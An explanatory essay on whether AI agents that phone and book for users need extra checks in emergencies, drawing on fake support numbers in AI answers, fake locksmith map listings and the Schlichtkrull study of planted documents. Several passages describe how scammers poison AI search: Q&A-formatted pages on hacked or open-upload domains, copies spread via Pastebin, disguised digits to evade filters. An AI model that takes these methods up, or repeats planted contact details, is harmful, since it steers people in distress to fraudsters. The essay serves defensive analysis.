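# Should AI agents require more verification when a user faces an emergency?

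## What is being asked, and the terms needed to answer it

An AI agent is a system that takes actions for a user, such as searching, calling, booking or paying, rather than only answering questions. Suppose a woman comes home at eleven at night without her keys and tells the agent on her phone to get a locksmith. The agent finds a number within seconds. It can't tell from the listing whether the number belongs to a locksmith three streets away or to a scammer using a local-sounding name, who will charge her several times the quoted price once the lock is off the door.

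Before it calls, the agent could search for the business in a licensing register or compare the number with the one on the firm's own website. During the call, it could ask for the firm's legal name. These checks all take time, while she waits on the doorstep. A request is urgent if waiting makes the user's situation worse. The question is whether an agent should check more before it acts on an urgent request.

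Urgency is a reason to check more because people in a hurry compare fewer offers, and scammers target them with fake locksmith listings on maps and fake customer-service numbers in search results and AI answers. But urgency also makes each minute of delay more harmful, which is a reason to check less. The agent does not know in advance which users would be defrauded, so extra checks equally delay users whose first search result is an honest locksmith.

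### What agents can do today

The harm from a false phone number depends on how much the agent does without the user. In the least autonomous case, the agent only suggests a number and the user dials it. She may then notice that the man who answers will not name his firm or give a price.

An agent that does a little more makes calls but doesn't commit the user to anything. In Google's search engine, a user can look up a service such as auto repair, tap a button marked "Have AI check pricing" and fill in a form. Google then phones several nearby businesses and emails her the quotes, but doesn't make a booking. This takes about 30 minutes, which is reasonable for someone pricing a haircut but long for someone locked out of her home. Google's May 2026 announcement, *A new era for AI Search*, gives home repair, beauty and pet care as examples of the trades it would call. If one of the businesses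 were fraudulent, it would learn what the user needs and perhaps her name, and its quote would arrive in the same email as the honest ones, but she would still have to choose it.

Agents at the far end of the range make phone calls, bookings and payments. One is Google's Gemini Tasks, which began in May 2026 as Gemini Spark and was renamed in October (Steele, 2026, *Gemini can now handle task requests for free, including calls to businesses*). Google made it free in six countries on 17 November, according to *Put Gemini to work for you* by Josh Woodward (2026), the Google vice president in charge of the Gemini app. By 3 December Google had extended it to 184 more markets, though not yet to Europe (Simons, 2026, *Gemini Tasks is now going global, but Europe has to wait*). At the November launch, Google offered phone calls to businesses only in the United States, and not in Indiana, Louisiana,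 Minnesota, Montana or Nebraska. The agent can also sign in to websites with the user's stored passwords and pay with card tokens, which are substitutes for the real card number (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*).

Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026) retells Woodward's example of how fast Gemini can work. Woodward asked for an early Friday service appointment for the family car at one of the two nearest dealerships. In under five minutes, Gemini found both on Google Maps, called them at the same time, disclosed that it was an AI, waited on hold, booked a slot and put it in the calendar.

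Meta's competing assistant, Muse, phones US businesses for subscribers who pay at least $20 a month (Keverenge (2026), in *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month*). It can schedule appointments, make reservations and wait on hold (Bell (2026), in *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf*).

Booking an appointment at a car dealership is an easy case because the dealership has a showroom and a brand name, and an appointment on Friday leaves the car's owner some time to notice a mistake. Calling a locksmith takes the same steps and could take the same five minutes, but it ends with a stranger on the way to the user's home.

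Google has built safeguards into Tasks. Gemini pauses for confirmation before critical steps such as clicking "Buy", the user can set a hard spending cap, and filters look for prompt injection, meaning instructions that an attacker hides in a web page for an AI system to obey. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*, a help page from before the name change, says Gemini should also ask before sending communications or submitting web forms, and warns that the safeguards do not guarantee protection against all risks. These measures help when an agent misunderstands the user or buys the wrong thing, but they help less against a false locksmith. The woman on the doorstep will confirm the booking because she wants a locksmith and knows no more about the business than the agent does. The spending cap limits only what Gemini pays, so the man at the door can still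 demand more in cash.

Filters for hidden instructions have a similar gap, because a false phone number is not an instruction. In *Attacks by Content*, Schlichtkrull (2025) gave this kind of deception its name. The attacker puts false or misleading information where an agent will read it and leaves the agent to draw the wrong conclusion. Schlichtkrull tested 19 language models on 60 invented cases. In each, a search had returned a planted document, and the model had to decide whether to include it in a summary for the user. With no protection, the models passed on 62 to 98 percent of the attacks, depending on the model. Adding a fact-check and a warning about the source lowered the range to 0 to 32 percent.

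Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and putting a document in a summary is a milder act than phoning a business, so the rates are a poor guide to how often a current agent would call a fake locksmith. The size of the drop is more informative, because the same models did much better once they had evidence from outside the suspect document, and a check provides that kind of evidence. Schlichtkrull also acknowledged that each extra round of searching and reasoning makes the agent slower and more expensive to run.

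Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* describes screen automation, a beta feature that lets Gemini operate apps on the user's phone to book a ride or order food. Google tells users to avoid it "for emergencies" because Gemini still makes mistakes, and holds them responsible for what Gemini does during a task. A user who follows this cautious advice still has to find help, without Gemini and possibly from the same search results.

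### Three kinds of emergency

People use "emergency" for both a heart attack and a missed connecting flight. An agent that treated the two alike would handle at least one of them badly, so it helps to distinguish three kinds of emergency.

The first involves danger to life or health, such as a fire, a smell of gas, or a child who has swallowed something. Minutes can decide the outcome. The right contact is often a public emergency number that the agent doesn't need to look up, though it may have to search for a poison helpline or a late-night pharmacy.

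The second kind is a loss that grows by the hour. A thief with a stolen card keeps spending until the bank blocks it, and someone who hijacks an email account can use it to reset the passwords of other accounts. Here, contacting the wrong party can be worse than contacting no one. If the agent looks for the bank's fraud line and reaches a fake support line, a number that scammers present as a company's customer service, the user may give the scammers money or information that the first thief didn't get.

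The third is a pressing inconvenience, such as a lockout or a cancelled flight. Waiting means lost sleep, discomfort and perhaps paying for a hotel room. That can be serious for someone short of money, but an extra ten minutes rarely changes the outcome.

The kind of emergency depends on the circumstances rather than on the service the user asks for. If a user is locked out with a toddler inside and a pan on the stove, there is a danger to life, and the right call is probably to the fire brigade. An agent that sorted requests by the word "locksmith" would miss this. An agent may therefore have to ask whether anyone is in danger before it can decide how to handle the request.

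### Where the pressure comes from

In all of these examples, the pressure comes from the event. The woman is in a hurry because it is late and she is cold, not because anyone is rushing her. Imposed urgency, by contrast, is time pressure that the other party creates, as when a caller says "pay now or lose the account".

One way to tell a deadline set by events from one imposed by another party is to ask whether it would exist without that party. The woman who is locked out would still be locked out if there were no locksmith. But if a caller tells her that her savings will vanish unless she moves them within the hour, the deadline exists only because the caller set it. Users often report an imposed deadline as if it were an event ("my account closes at six, call this number"), so an agent has reason to find out how the user learned of it.

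A real emergency and imposed urgency can also occur together. For example, a locksmith may come to help a user who is locked out, then say the price will double unless she agrees at once. Imposed urgency is evidence about the person or organization contacting the user, while a lockout by itself is evidence only about the user's situation. But imposed urgency doesn't prove fraud, since banks send genuine alerts that ask for a quick reply, and an airline may hold a seat for only twenty minutes.

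### Contacts, checks and mistakes

A contact is the phone number, website or business through which the agent proposes to get help. A check, or verification, is any step that gives evidence about whether a contact is genuine. Asking a locksmith for a price is a check only if the answer would help tell an honest firm from a dishonest one.

An invented example illustrates the other terms. A city has 100 locksmith listings, 10 of which are fraudulent. The base rate, the share of contacts of a given kind that are fraudulent before anything is checked, is therefore 10 percent. The agent runs the same check on all 100 listings. It rejects 8 of the 10 fraudulent ones and mistakenly rejects 9 of the 90 genuine ones, perhaps because a small firm has no website to compare.

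| | Agent uses the contact | Agent turns it away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fraudulent (10) | 2 false acceptances | 8 |
| Genuine (90) | 81 | 9 false rejections |

A false acceptance occurs when the agent uses a fraudulent contact, and a false rejection occurs when it turns away a genuine one. Of the 83 listings that pass the check, 2 are fraudulent, so the check lowers the probability of fraud from 10 percent to about 2.4 percent.

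That improvement harms the nine honest locksmiths, who lose a job, and their would-be customers, who wait while the agent looks for someone else. In a large city the agent can quickly call another locksmith, but in a village there may be no other, and then a false rejection leaves the user where she started. The delay cost is what the user loses while the agent checks. For the woman outside her flat, it might be twenty minutes in the cold, plus the risk that the one locksmith still working takes another job.

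The evidence threshold is the highest probability of fraud at which the agent will still use a contact, so a stricter threshold means a lower probability. The amount of checking is the work needed to reduce the probability of fraud from its starting value to that threshold, and it can increase even when the threshold becomes less strict.

An example shows how that last possibility, in which the agent demands less certainty but does more checking, can arise. Suppose a user wants a plumber for next month, and the agent will accept a 3 percent chance of fraud. Only 2 percent of the plumbers in its source are fraudulent, so it needs no check. For the lockout, the same agent accepts a 5 percent chance because the user is suffering. But 10 percent of the listed locksmiths are fraudulent, so it has to run the check in the table before it may call anyone. A proposal that agents "require more verification"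 in an emergency could therefore mean that they should demand more certainty or that they should do more checking.

### Four possible policies

A designer has four broad options for what urgency should do to an agent's behaviour:

- Check more when it is urgent. The agent treats urgency as a warning sign, and responds with additional checks, a stricter threshold or both.
- Check the same. The agent follows one procedure for a given kind of contact, whether the user needs help tonight or next month. Nobody can change the procedure by claiming an emergency.
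- Check less. The agent treats delay as the main danger and uses the first plausible contact, perhaps with a warning to the user that it has not confirmed who they are.
- Let the stakes decide. Urgency has no fixed effect. The agent considers the base rate for that kind of contact, what a false acceptance would cost this user, and what the delay would cost her, so that a stolen card and a lockout may get different treatment although both are urgent. Schlichtkrull's suggestion that agents save effort on low-stakes claims by giving them cheaper checks is a version of this policy, without the delay cost to the user.

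## Fake support lines in search results and AI answers

How carefully an agent should check a phone number depends on how often the numbers it finds are fake and what happens to people who call the fake ones. Customer service lines provide some evidence on both, because scammers have for years used fake support numbers to target people who need to change a flight or block a card.

### How a false number reaches the user

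A scammer writes a short document that poses a question customers are likely to type, such as how to reach a live person at a particular airline, and answers it with a phone number the scammer controls. The security company Aurascape published an investigation of such documents in December 2025. The technology site Gizmodo summarized the method as copying the wording of likely questions, using a plain question-and-answer or list format, and repeating the impersonated company's name beside the number several times.

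The scammer then needs a website that search engines trust, and one way to get it is to break in. *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* (Couch-Friedman, 2026) lists universities, charities, museums, religious institutions and government bodies among the victims, and explains that the scammers hide the new files from the sites' administrators. Scammers may not need to break into some sites. *SEO Poisoning Is Abusing LLMs*, a July 2025 report by the security company ZeroFox, describes dozens of PDFs with false contact details that had appeared on the University of Michigan's file-sharing drive within 24 hours, and similar files on the site of Pennsylvania's gambling regulator. ZeroFox advises site owners to put logins on their upload pages, which suggests that some of them accept files from anyone. The easiest method is to post a Yelp review, a YouTube description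 or a comment on the book site Goodreads.

A planted source is a page, review, PDF or image that someone puts online so that search engines and AI systems will repeat false contact details. Scammers make many copies of each one. They also post long lists of links to the copies on Pastebin, a text-sharing site, probably to make search engines more likely to index the copies.

When a user asks an AI system for the airline's number, the system searches the web, retrieves pages that match the question and writes an answer from them. A planted page can match better than anything on the airline's own site because its author wrote it to match such questions. Its domain may also help. According to ZeroFox, systems such as Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot score sources partly by domain, so a page on a university or government site counts for more, though ZeroFox gives no direct evidence of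 how either system ranks pages.

The AI answer leaves out context that might have warned a person. Someone who opened a PDF about airline refunds on a gambling regulator's website might wonder why it was there, but an AI answer can present the phone number without that context and call it the official line. In Security Boulevard's *AI Overviews Rife With Scam Phone Numbers* (2026), Ram Varadarajan, the head of the security company Acalvio, compares this to laundering because it turns misinformation into an authoritative answer.

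The last step of the scam is the phone call. EVZ, the European Consumer Centre in Germany, describes fake airline hotlines that take the traveller's card details by phone and then email her a link to confirm the booking. The scammers can charge the card whether or not she clicks the link. Other scammers persuade callers to install remote-maintenance software, supposedly to help with the booking, which gives the scammers access to the caller's phone or computer.

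Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) describes a less obvious scam, in which call centres offer to do what the caller wanted but charge far more than the official rate. A caller whose flight does get changed may never learn that she reached the wrong company, so complaints probably understate how common this version is.

Scammers can also buy advertisements. ConsumerAffairs' *This simple travel scam cost one traveler $12,000* (2026) warns of sponsored search results that look official. It retells a *Wall Street Journal* story about an experienced traveller who found a fake airline number through Google while handling a routine flight change and lost more than $12,000.

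### Two travellers who called

Marcia Hannon was one of six travellers in their seventies and eighties who were due to fly from Boston to Geneva by way of Zurich. Swiss International Air Lines changed one of the flights, leaving the group too little time to make its connection. Hannon took on the job of changing the tickets. She tried the phone number printed on them, but it no longer worked. The airline's website had a chat window, where 47 people were ahead of her, and she could find no other contact details. After more than an hour there were still 47 people ahead of her, so she searched Google.

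She called the number that Google displayed, which may have come from an AI answer or from the ordinary results. A man answered immediately and offered to change the tickets and refund the old ones if she signed a credit card authorization form. The form arrived by email under the Swiss logo, and she signed and returned it at once. Moments later, American Express notified her of a $4,500 charge from Whop, a digital marketplace with no connection to Swiss. She hung up and reported the fraud. American Express had already flagged the charge as suspicious and stopped it before it went through.

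Couch-Friedman, who investigates travellers' complaints for the travel site The Points Guy, presents Hannon's story as one of many. Another person complained to the American Better Business Bureau's Scam Tracker that Google's AI assistant gave them a false Swiss number, although the bureau doesn't verify such reports.

Hannon had already done what most advice on these scams recommends. Aurascape tells travellers to confirm numbers on the company's website or app, and the British telecoms company Virgin Media O2 tells customers to use the number on the website, in the app or on the bill. Hannon started with her ticket and then tried the website, but she reached nobody, which gave an advantage to the scammers, who did answer the phone.

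An agent that used only official numbers would have sent her back to a dead phone line and a queue that didn't move. Comparing the false number with the airline's website would have given only weak evidence, because she had found no working number there. An agent might still have helped by keeping her place in the chat while it looked for another genuine way to reach the airline, such as a Swiss office in another country.

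Alex Rivlin, who runs a real estate company in Las Vegas, needed a shuttle to catch a cruise ship in Venice. The Washington Post's *Google's AI pointed him to a customer service number* (2025) describes how he looked for Royal Caribbean's phone number in the cruise line's app, didn't find it and searched Google instead. He called the number highlighted in Google's AI Overview, the AI-written summary that appears with some search results.

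The man who answered knew what the shuttles cost and where they stopped in Venice. When Rivlin questioned some fees and gratuities, the man explained them convincingly. He offered to waive the shuttle fee, and Rivlin agreed to pay $768. The charge appeared under an unfamiliar company name, which made Rivlin suspicious, and two more false charges followed the next day. Rivlin cancelled the card and got the charges reversed. The *Post* and Mike Blumenthal, who analyzes how people search, later found that Google and ChatGPT gave the same number for other cruise lines, including Disney and Princess.

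Royal Caribbean told the *Post* that its real number appears on its websites, in its apps and on its invoices. Rivlin missed it, but an agent that can read a whole website in seconds probably would have found it and noticed that the numbers differed. Searching for the false number would also have helped, since competing cruise lines don't share a customer service line. The agent would have learned little by questioning the man on the phone, because he already had good answers.

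Hannon and Rivlin both avoided serious losses because they had used credit cards. Couch-Friedman warns that banks and card companies now refund such charges less often. An agent therefore can't rely on refunds to keep the cost of trusting a fake support line small.

### What the security companies found

Much of the evidence on planted sources comes from companies that sell protection against online threats. These companies benefit if the threat looks large, and they report examples rather than rates. The examples are still useful because they show what AI systems returned and which pages the answers were based on.

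Aurascape's researchers asked an AI assistant for the "official Emirates Airlines reservations number". The assistant, which Gizmodo identifies as the AI search engine Perplexity, gave them a scam call centre's number and labelled it as the official hotline. When they asked about booking a British Airways flight, they got the same number. Google's AI Overview gave several false Emirates numbers, with step-by-step booking instructions. Frank on Fraud's *AI Search Poisoning*, a fraud blogger's account of the findings, adds that scammers had hacked or manipulated all ten sources Google's answer cited.

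An agent that counted sources would have treated those ten pages as strong confirmation, but if the same scammers planted all of them, they are no stronger evidence than one page. A useful check needs an independent source, one that neither relies on the same false page nor comes from the same scammer. The airline's own website usually qualifies, unlike an eleventh PDF from a search for the same phrase.

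Aurascape also found that some correct answers drew on planted sources. In several tests, the AI system gave the airline's real contact details but took other parts of its answer from pages that contained scam numbers. A tester who checked only the final number would have recorded a success, even though the system had also retrieved a scam number.

Aurascape believed it had uncovered the first real campaign of this kind, but ZeroFox had described the same technique more than four months earlier. It is also unclear how easily the attack works, since Gizmodo ran a few quick tests after Aurascape's report and did not get a false number. Perplexity declined to give any number for Emirates, explained that many of the ones online belonged to third-party agencies, and pointed to the airline's website. That answer is safe for most people, but it would have left someone in Hannon's position still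 without help.

Graphika's *Dial F for Fraud* deals with people who may already have lost money to a thief. Graphika, which sells analysis of online threats, found planted PDFs on 14 websites that scammers had probably broken into, including university pages and local government portals. The PDFs listed fake support numbers for the payment services Apple Pay, Venmo and Cash App. Graphika had tracked one of the numbers in nearly identical scams since November 2016, long before search engines wrote AI summaries.

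Graphika closely analysed one AI Overview that listed a scammer's number, surrounded by accurate advice, as a key contact for reporting fraud. The people who answered asked callers for sensitive account information. A user trying to report one scam can therefore reach another scammer, which is a good reason to check a fraud line before calling it, even though the delay may cost the user money. How often this happens is unknown. Graphika didn't count callers, and some of the PDFs it studied targeted people with less urgent questions, such as how to add money to Apple Pay without a debit card.

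Criminals have also begun to phone theft victims directly. The Hacker News' *Fake Apple Support AI Calls Target Stolen-Device Owners for Passcodes* (2026) describes an operation called AnonyMousKIT, in which AI voice agents pose as Apple Support and call the owners of stolen devices. They ask for the device's passcode, the owner's Apple login and the one-time codes that protect the account. The victim has good reason to want Apple's help, but a caller who mentions the theft isn't necessarily from Apple, since the thieves know about it too.

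The largest count comes from the study Dark Sourcery, which the Israeli security researchers Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz published in September 2026. Their detection system found attacks that impersonated 374 well-known brands, including Delta, Lufthansa, Airbnb, Chase and Wells Fargo. According to Globes, thousands of new posts appear each day. Some scammers put emojis and unusual characters in their phone numbers, so the numbers get past filters but AI systems can still read them. Even after a site deletes a false page, AI systems still get it from copies in web archives.

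Scammers have tried this with 374 brands, so a designer can't handle the problem with a short list of risky companies. The figure doesn't measure how many attempts produced a false answer or how many people then called.

### How Google and OpenAI have responded

Google told *The Washington Post* in 2025 that AI Overviews and search results effectively direct people to official customer service information for common types of searches. It said it had taken action on several of the false phone numbers and was working on broader improvements for rarer queries. OpenAI said that many of the pages behind ChatGPT's false cruise number seemed to have disappeared, and that its answers can take time to update after a site removes abusive content.

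The Dark Sourcery researchers got less from Google and OpenAI a year later. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские эксперты* (2026) and Globes give the same account of the replies. Google classified misleading AI answers as outside the scope of its Vulnerability Reward Program, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. OpenAI closed the report because the results were not reproducible, since a language model's answers vary from one query to the next. Most of the impersonated companies the researchers contacted also declined responsibility because nobody had broken into their systems.

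Google said only which department should receive such reports, not what its search team does about false numbers. OpenAI raised a real difficulty, but an answer that is hard to reproduce can still harm many people. If one answer in 50 contains the false number, a reviewer who asks ten times has about an 82 percent chance of missing it. Among 10,000 customers who ask, about 200 would get the scammer's number.

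Any changes the companies made had not ended the problem by late October 2026, when Couch-Friedman wrote that Google's AI Overview and AI Mode were presenting scam call centres as the official phone lines of many major travel companies.

Lily Ray, who works on search at the marketing firm Amsive, told the *Post* that people would be safer if Google showed no AI Overviews when they search for a company's number. She and Blumenthal also argue that Google already has databases of vetted business information and should take phone numbers only from them. That restriction seems right for an airline or a cruise line, because one vetted number can serve millions of customers. It would do less for a one-man plumbing firm that no database covers, and it would not have helped Hannon if the database held the same dead number as her ticket.

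### Wrong numbers and fraudulent numbers

AI systems also give out wrong phone numbers that have nothing to do with scammers. The most detailed count is Seer Interactive's *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*. Seer is a marketing agency that sells services to improve how companies appear in AI answers, so it too stands to gain from an alarming figure.

Seer asked seven AI systems 178 questions, such as what Chase Bank's phone number is. They gave a number 91 percent of the time. Only 64 percent of those numbers matched one on the company's customer service pages, and Seer calls the other 36 percent "incorrect" in its title. Seer also ranks the systems by accuracy, from Gemini at 89 percent to ChatGPT at 68 percent. Even the lowest of these rates is above the overall 64 percent, so the ranking must use a different measure.

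A number that is missing from the customer service page may still be genuine. In Seer's example of the hotel group IHG, Google's AI Overview gave one number, an AI model gave another that came from a complaints site, and IHG's website listed several more by country. Seer acknowledges that all of them may lead to IHG. Other mismatches might be old lines or head-office switchboards. Some are presumably scams, since Seer did the count after a Reddit user posted a scam number that ChatGPT had given for Chase. But Seer did not sort the mismatches by cause. If every number on a customer service page is genuine, between zero and 36 percent of these answers gave scam numbers. The true rate is probably much closer to zero, since large companies have many real lines that their main service page omits.

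An agent that accepted only numbers from the customer service page would have rejected more than a third of the numbers in Seer's test, and perhaps most of those were genuine. Rejecting a genuine number does little harm when the question is routine, because the agent can use a number from the page instead, but it does much more harm if nobody is answering the lines on the page.

Seer also found that when an AI system cited a page for a support number, the number was on that page 93 percent of the time. The systems were copying numbers and rarely inventing them, and 59 percent of the sources they cited belonged to third parties, most often GetHuman, a directory of customer service contacts. Opening the cited page to confirm a number is therefore a weak check, because an agent would nearly always find the number there, even if the page were a planted PDF.

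### Tech-support scams

Long before AI answers existed, scammers invented emergencies to get people to call fake support lines. In a typical tech-support scam, a virus warning with a phone number fills the user's screen, and the window may be hard to close. When the user calls, the scammer asks them to install remote-access software so that he can look at the computer, then points to harmless files or error messages as proof of an infection. He charges for an unnecessary repair or uses his access to get into the user's bank account.

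This is the clearest case of imposed urgency, so an agent asked to "call the number on my screen" should check whether the emergency is real before it considers the number. That check would not have helped Hannon, whose emergency was real. The scams do overlap once the victim is on the phone. False technicians use remote-access software, and EVZ warns that fake airline hotlines do too.

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3, 2026) received 47,794 complaints about tech and customer support fraud in 2025. It had received 37,560 in 2023 and 36,002 in 2024, according to CU Times' *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (2026), so complaints rose by about a third from 2024 to 2025. Reported losses grew faster, from $1.46 billion to $2.13 billion, according to the cybersecurity blog Security Point Break (2026). IC3 recorded larger losses only for investment fraud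 and business email compromise, in which criminals use email to divert a company's payments. People aged 60 and over reported about $1 billion of the support-fraud losses, according to the technology site Techlicious.

The 2025 figures average roughly $45,000 per complaint, many times what the false agents tried to take from Hannon or Rivlin. One likely reason is that remote access lets a scammer empty a savings account, while a false airline agent usually gets only a card number. Another is that people who lose a few hundred dollars, or get it back, may not bother to contact the FBI. AARP, the American organization for older people, notes that fraud often goes unreported.

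The FBI's totals combine people who saw a pop-up, people who received a call and people who went looking for a company's number. An agent that finds contacts for its user mainly affects the last group, and the totals do not show how much of the $2.13 billion that group lost.

### How often a search for help ends at a scammer

None of these investigations measured how often urgent searches for help end at a scammer, so an agent has no base rate to start from. Measuring this would require collecting searches from people in real difficulty, recording every number that the search engine or AI system returned, and finding out who answered each one.

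The closest available data come from a survey that Virgin Media O2 published in April 2026. In it, 13 percent of people in Britain said a search engine or AI tool had shown them a false customer service number, including 27 percent of those aged 25 to 34. Another 22 percent of all respondents were unsure whether a number they had found online was genuine.

Those are shares of people, and the share of searches must be far smaller, because each person may have looked up dozens of numbers over the years. The answers also depend on whether people could tell a false number from a real one. Someone who overpaid a false agent but got her new ticket would answer no, while someone who reached a slow but genuine call centre might wrongly answer yes. The figure for younger adults could be higher because they see more false numbers, or only because they recognize more of them.

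Even an accurate average rate of fake support numbers across all searches might understate the rate for urgent ones. Google defended its AI Overviews by saying they work for common types of searches, and Seer's test used plain questions about well-known companies. People in trouble often ask for something less common, such as how to reach a live person at Swiss when the printed number doesn't work, or how to contact a cruise line's shuttle desk in Venice. Few genuine pages answer questions like these, so a planted page has less competition.

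## Fake map listings for locksmiths, towing and plumbers

Most people can't name a locksmith in their city, so a scammer can invent one, whereas a scammer who poses as an airline has to compete with the airline's own website. Researchers have also had access to Google's records of fake map listings, so there is an estimate of how common fake locksmith listings are, but no such estimate for fake customer service lines.

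### How the scheme works

Scammers create Google Maps listings with a local phone number and an address where nobody works, and calls go to a call centre. According to Fong (2026), in *Better Business Bureau: How to avoid locksmith scams*, the person who answers may say only "Hello, locksmith services" and quote as little as $15. The worker who arrives, often unlicensed, finds reasons to charge hundreds of dollars more. He may insist on drilling the lock and selling the customer a new one, although a skilled locksmith can open almost any lock without drilling.

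The British consumer organization Which? published two recent cases on 1 December 2026 (Cavaglieri, in *Which? warns of locksmith 'bait-and-switch' traps*). In one, Richard, from Bolton, pulled his front door shut with the key inside while he and his wife were looking after their two-year-old granddaughter. A locksmith they found through Google quoted a call-out charge of about £50. Forty minutes later a man arrived and, by Richard's account, started by drilling the lock. He then charged £456 to supply and fit a new one. The couple paid because they wanted to get the cold toddler indoors.

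The scheme depends on the caller being in a hurry, both when choosing a firm and when the worker names the real price. Someone locked out tends to take the first firm that answers, while someone who wants a new lock next week can phone several and may wonder why one is so cheap. Refusing the real price means starting again, which for Richard meant another search and perhaps another 40 minutes outside, with a drilled lock in the front door. The scammer can therefore charge far more than the job is worth, as long as paying seems better than waiting.

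Google uses the term "duress verticals" for services that people need in urgent or stressful situations, such as locksmiths and towing companies (CBS News, *Google finds 10,000 fake listings on Google Maps, sues alleged network of scammers*, 2025).

The phrase describes the trade, and a customer may be in no hurry. In the other Which? case, an elderly couple in Somerset clicked on the top search result, which advertised prices from £39, and paid £726 for what they considered a basic lock change. The bill included £100 for an emergency call-out, but the account doesn't mention a lockout. A reputable local locksmith later told their daughter he would have charged no more than £200. An agent that checked locksmiths only when the user sounded desperate might not have protected this couple, because calm customers see the same false firms in their search results.

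The two families had called the same phone number, but their invoices named different companies. When Which? rang the number, a man answered on behalf of a third company, said he was only a call-centre operator and hung up.

A locksmith who uses their real identity can still raise the price at the door. The Chinese newspaper *Yangcheng Evening News* (2026) reports that a man in his seventies was locked out of his Shanghai flat in his underwear. A neighbour searched online and agreed a price of 150 yuan with a locksmith. The locksmith looked at the lock, said it was difficult and left, then came back 15 minutes later and asked for 450, which the man paid. The firm had registered with the police, as locksmiths there do, but registration doesn't limit what they charge. The firm would have passed an identity check, and the neighbour had already agreed a price, which is about as much as an agent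 could have done by phone.

### What Google's records show

*Pinning Down Abuse on Google Maps* (Huang, Grundman and colleagues, 2017) measured how common false listings were. Four of the seven authors worked at Google and three at the University of California, San Diego. They studied owner-registered business listings that appeared on Maps between June 2014 and September 2015. By January 2016 Google had suspended more than 100,000 of them for deceptive or harmful content. The researchers counted these as abusive and all other active listings as legitimate.

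Locksmiths made up 25.7 percent of the suspended listings, and plumbers, electricians and other contractors another 14.6 percent. These trades suit scammers because they travel to the customer, who never visits the address and so never discovers that it is false. The median suspended listing lasted 8.6 days, and scammers registered tens of thousands of new listings each month.

Google had checked these firms by mailing a postcard with a PIN to each new listing's address, and the owner had to enter the PIN online. To get around this, scammers rented boxes at UPS stores and used each address for tens or hundreds of listings. They could then move a listing across the country through a feature meant for correcting addresses that Google's software couldn't read. One locksmith passed the postcard check at a UPS store in White Plains, New York, and then appeared on the map in Yadkinville, North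 Carolina. Google has since closed that gap, but the example gives agents a reason not to treat a map listing as proof that a firm exists at that location.

Phone numbers were an imperfect way to tell fake listings from real ones. Among locksmith listings in the United States, 90.6 percent of the suspended ones and 33.7 percent of the active ones used internet phone numbers, which are cheap and easy to discard. An agent that refused to call such numbers would have avoided nine in ten of the known fakes, but also a third of the locksmiths that Google considered genuine.

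### How an average hides the risk

Suspended listings received only 0.5 percent of all impressions, or appearances in search results. Huang and colleagues also calculated, by trade, what share of the US listings that users saw was abusive, and what share of the US listings on the map was abusive on an average day.

| Category, United States | Abusive share of listings shown to users | Abusive share of listings on the map |
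| --- | --- | --- |
| Locksmiths | 11.1% | 42.7% |
| Other contractors, such as plumbers | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Car repair, towing and car dealers | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Restaurants and food delivery | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| All categories | 0.5% | 0.4% |

Users who searched for a locksmith encountered fake listings at about 22 times the average rate. The average barely reflects this because people seldom look for locksmiths. The published figures imply that locksmiths made up about 0.08 percent of the listings Americans saw. Even if all of those had been fake, the overall rate would have been below 0.6 percent.

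The average also includes many cases that did customers no harm. Restaurants accounted for 47.1 percent of all views of abusive listings, mostly because scammers took over restaurants' listings and collected a commission on each order. The restaurants lost money, but customers still received their food.

Rates varied just as much by place. In New York City, 15.6 percent of search results for locksmiths were abusive, compared with 83.3 percent in West Harrison, a small community north of the city. West Harrison had the highest rate the researchers found, so it is a poor guide to small towns in general. Still, an agent that used the national average there would have expected one in 200 results to be fake, when five in six were.

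The difference between 42.7 and 11.1 percent also matters to an agent. Many of the locksmiths on the map were fake, but Google's ranking kept most of them away from the top of the results. An agent that calls the first result benefits from that ranking. If the first few firms don't answer at two in the morning, an agent that continues down the list will probably encounter a larger share of fake listings.

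Users who searched in the categories that include plumbers and towing firms saw abusive listings slightly less often than average, although a burst pipe is as urgent as a lockout. That counts against treating every urgent trade as dangerous. But the category that includes towing also includes car dealers and repair shops, so towing could have a high rate that the category's average doesn't show, just as the overall average didn't show the rate for locksmiths. In that category, 11.4 percent of abusive listings had received their postcard at an address with ten or more listings, compared with 0.2 percent of active listings.

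### Blumenthal's objection

When the study came out, Google announced in *Keeping fake listings off Google Maps* (Grundman and Thomas, 2017) that "fewer than 0.5% of local searches lead to fake listings". It also said it now stopped 85 percent of fake listings before they appeared, and that the number of abusive listings had fallen 70 percent since June 2015.

The 0.5 percent is a share of listings shown, and one search shows several, so a larger share of searches may include a fake. If a search for a locksmith returned three listings, each with an independent 11.1 percent chance of being fake, about 30 percent of such searches would include at least one fake. The true share was probably lower because fakes cluster in certain places, but it would be well above 11 percent unless they clustered very tightly.

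Mike Blumenthal, the search analyst who helped trace the false cruise-line number, made a more basic objection in *Spam In, Garbage Out* (Blumenthal, 2017). He pointed out that the researchers had counted only the fakes that Google caught, so the 0.5 percent was the lowest possible estimate.

Huang and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't estimate how many abusive listings Google had overlooked, because a false locksmith's listing contains nothing visibly wrong. To check a listing, someone would have to call the number, hire whoever came and find out whether they had a licence.

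Blumenthal also complained that the researchers assumed people see every listing equally often, when scammers choose names that rank well. This is less persuasive, because they made that assumption only for the share of listings on the map. For the 0.5 percent and 11.1 percent figures, they used Google's records of how often each listing had appeared.

Blumenthal's main point is right, so a designer should read 11.1 percent as "at least 11.1 percent" for locksmiths in those years. The true rate is harder to estimate. His evidence that it was much higher was an experiment Google had run in San Diego.

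### The San Diego pilot

In October 2016 Google told locksmiths and plumbers in the San Diego area that it would remove them from its map unless they verified their identity. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Advanced Verification For Locksmiths & Plumbers To Reduce Map Spam* (2016) reports that each firm had to answer questions about its business and complete an application with Pinkerton, a security company, by 10 November. Pinkerton would normally need less than two weeks. Google applied these stricter checks to trades that people need in a hurry, but customers did not have to wait because the checks took place before they needed help.

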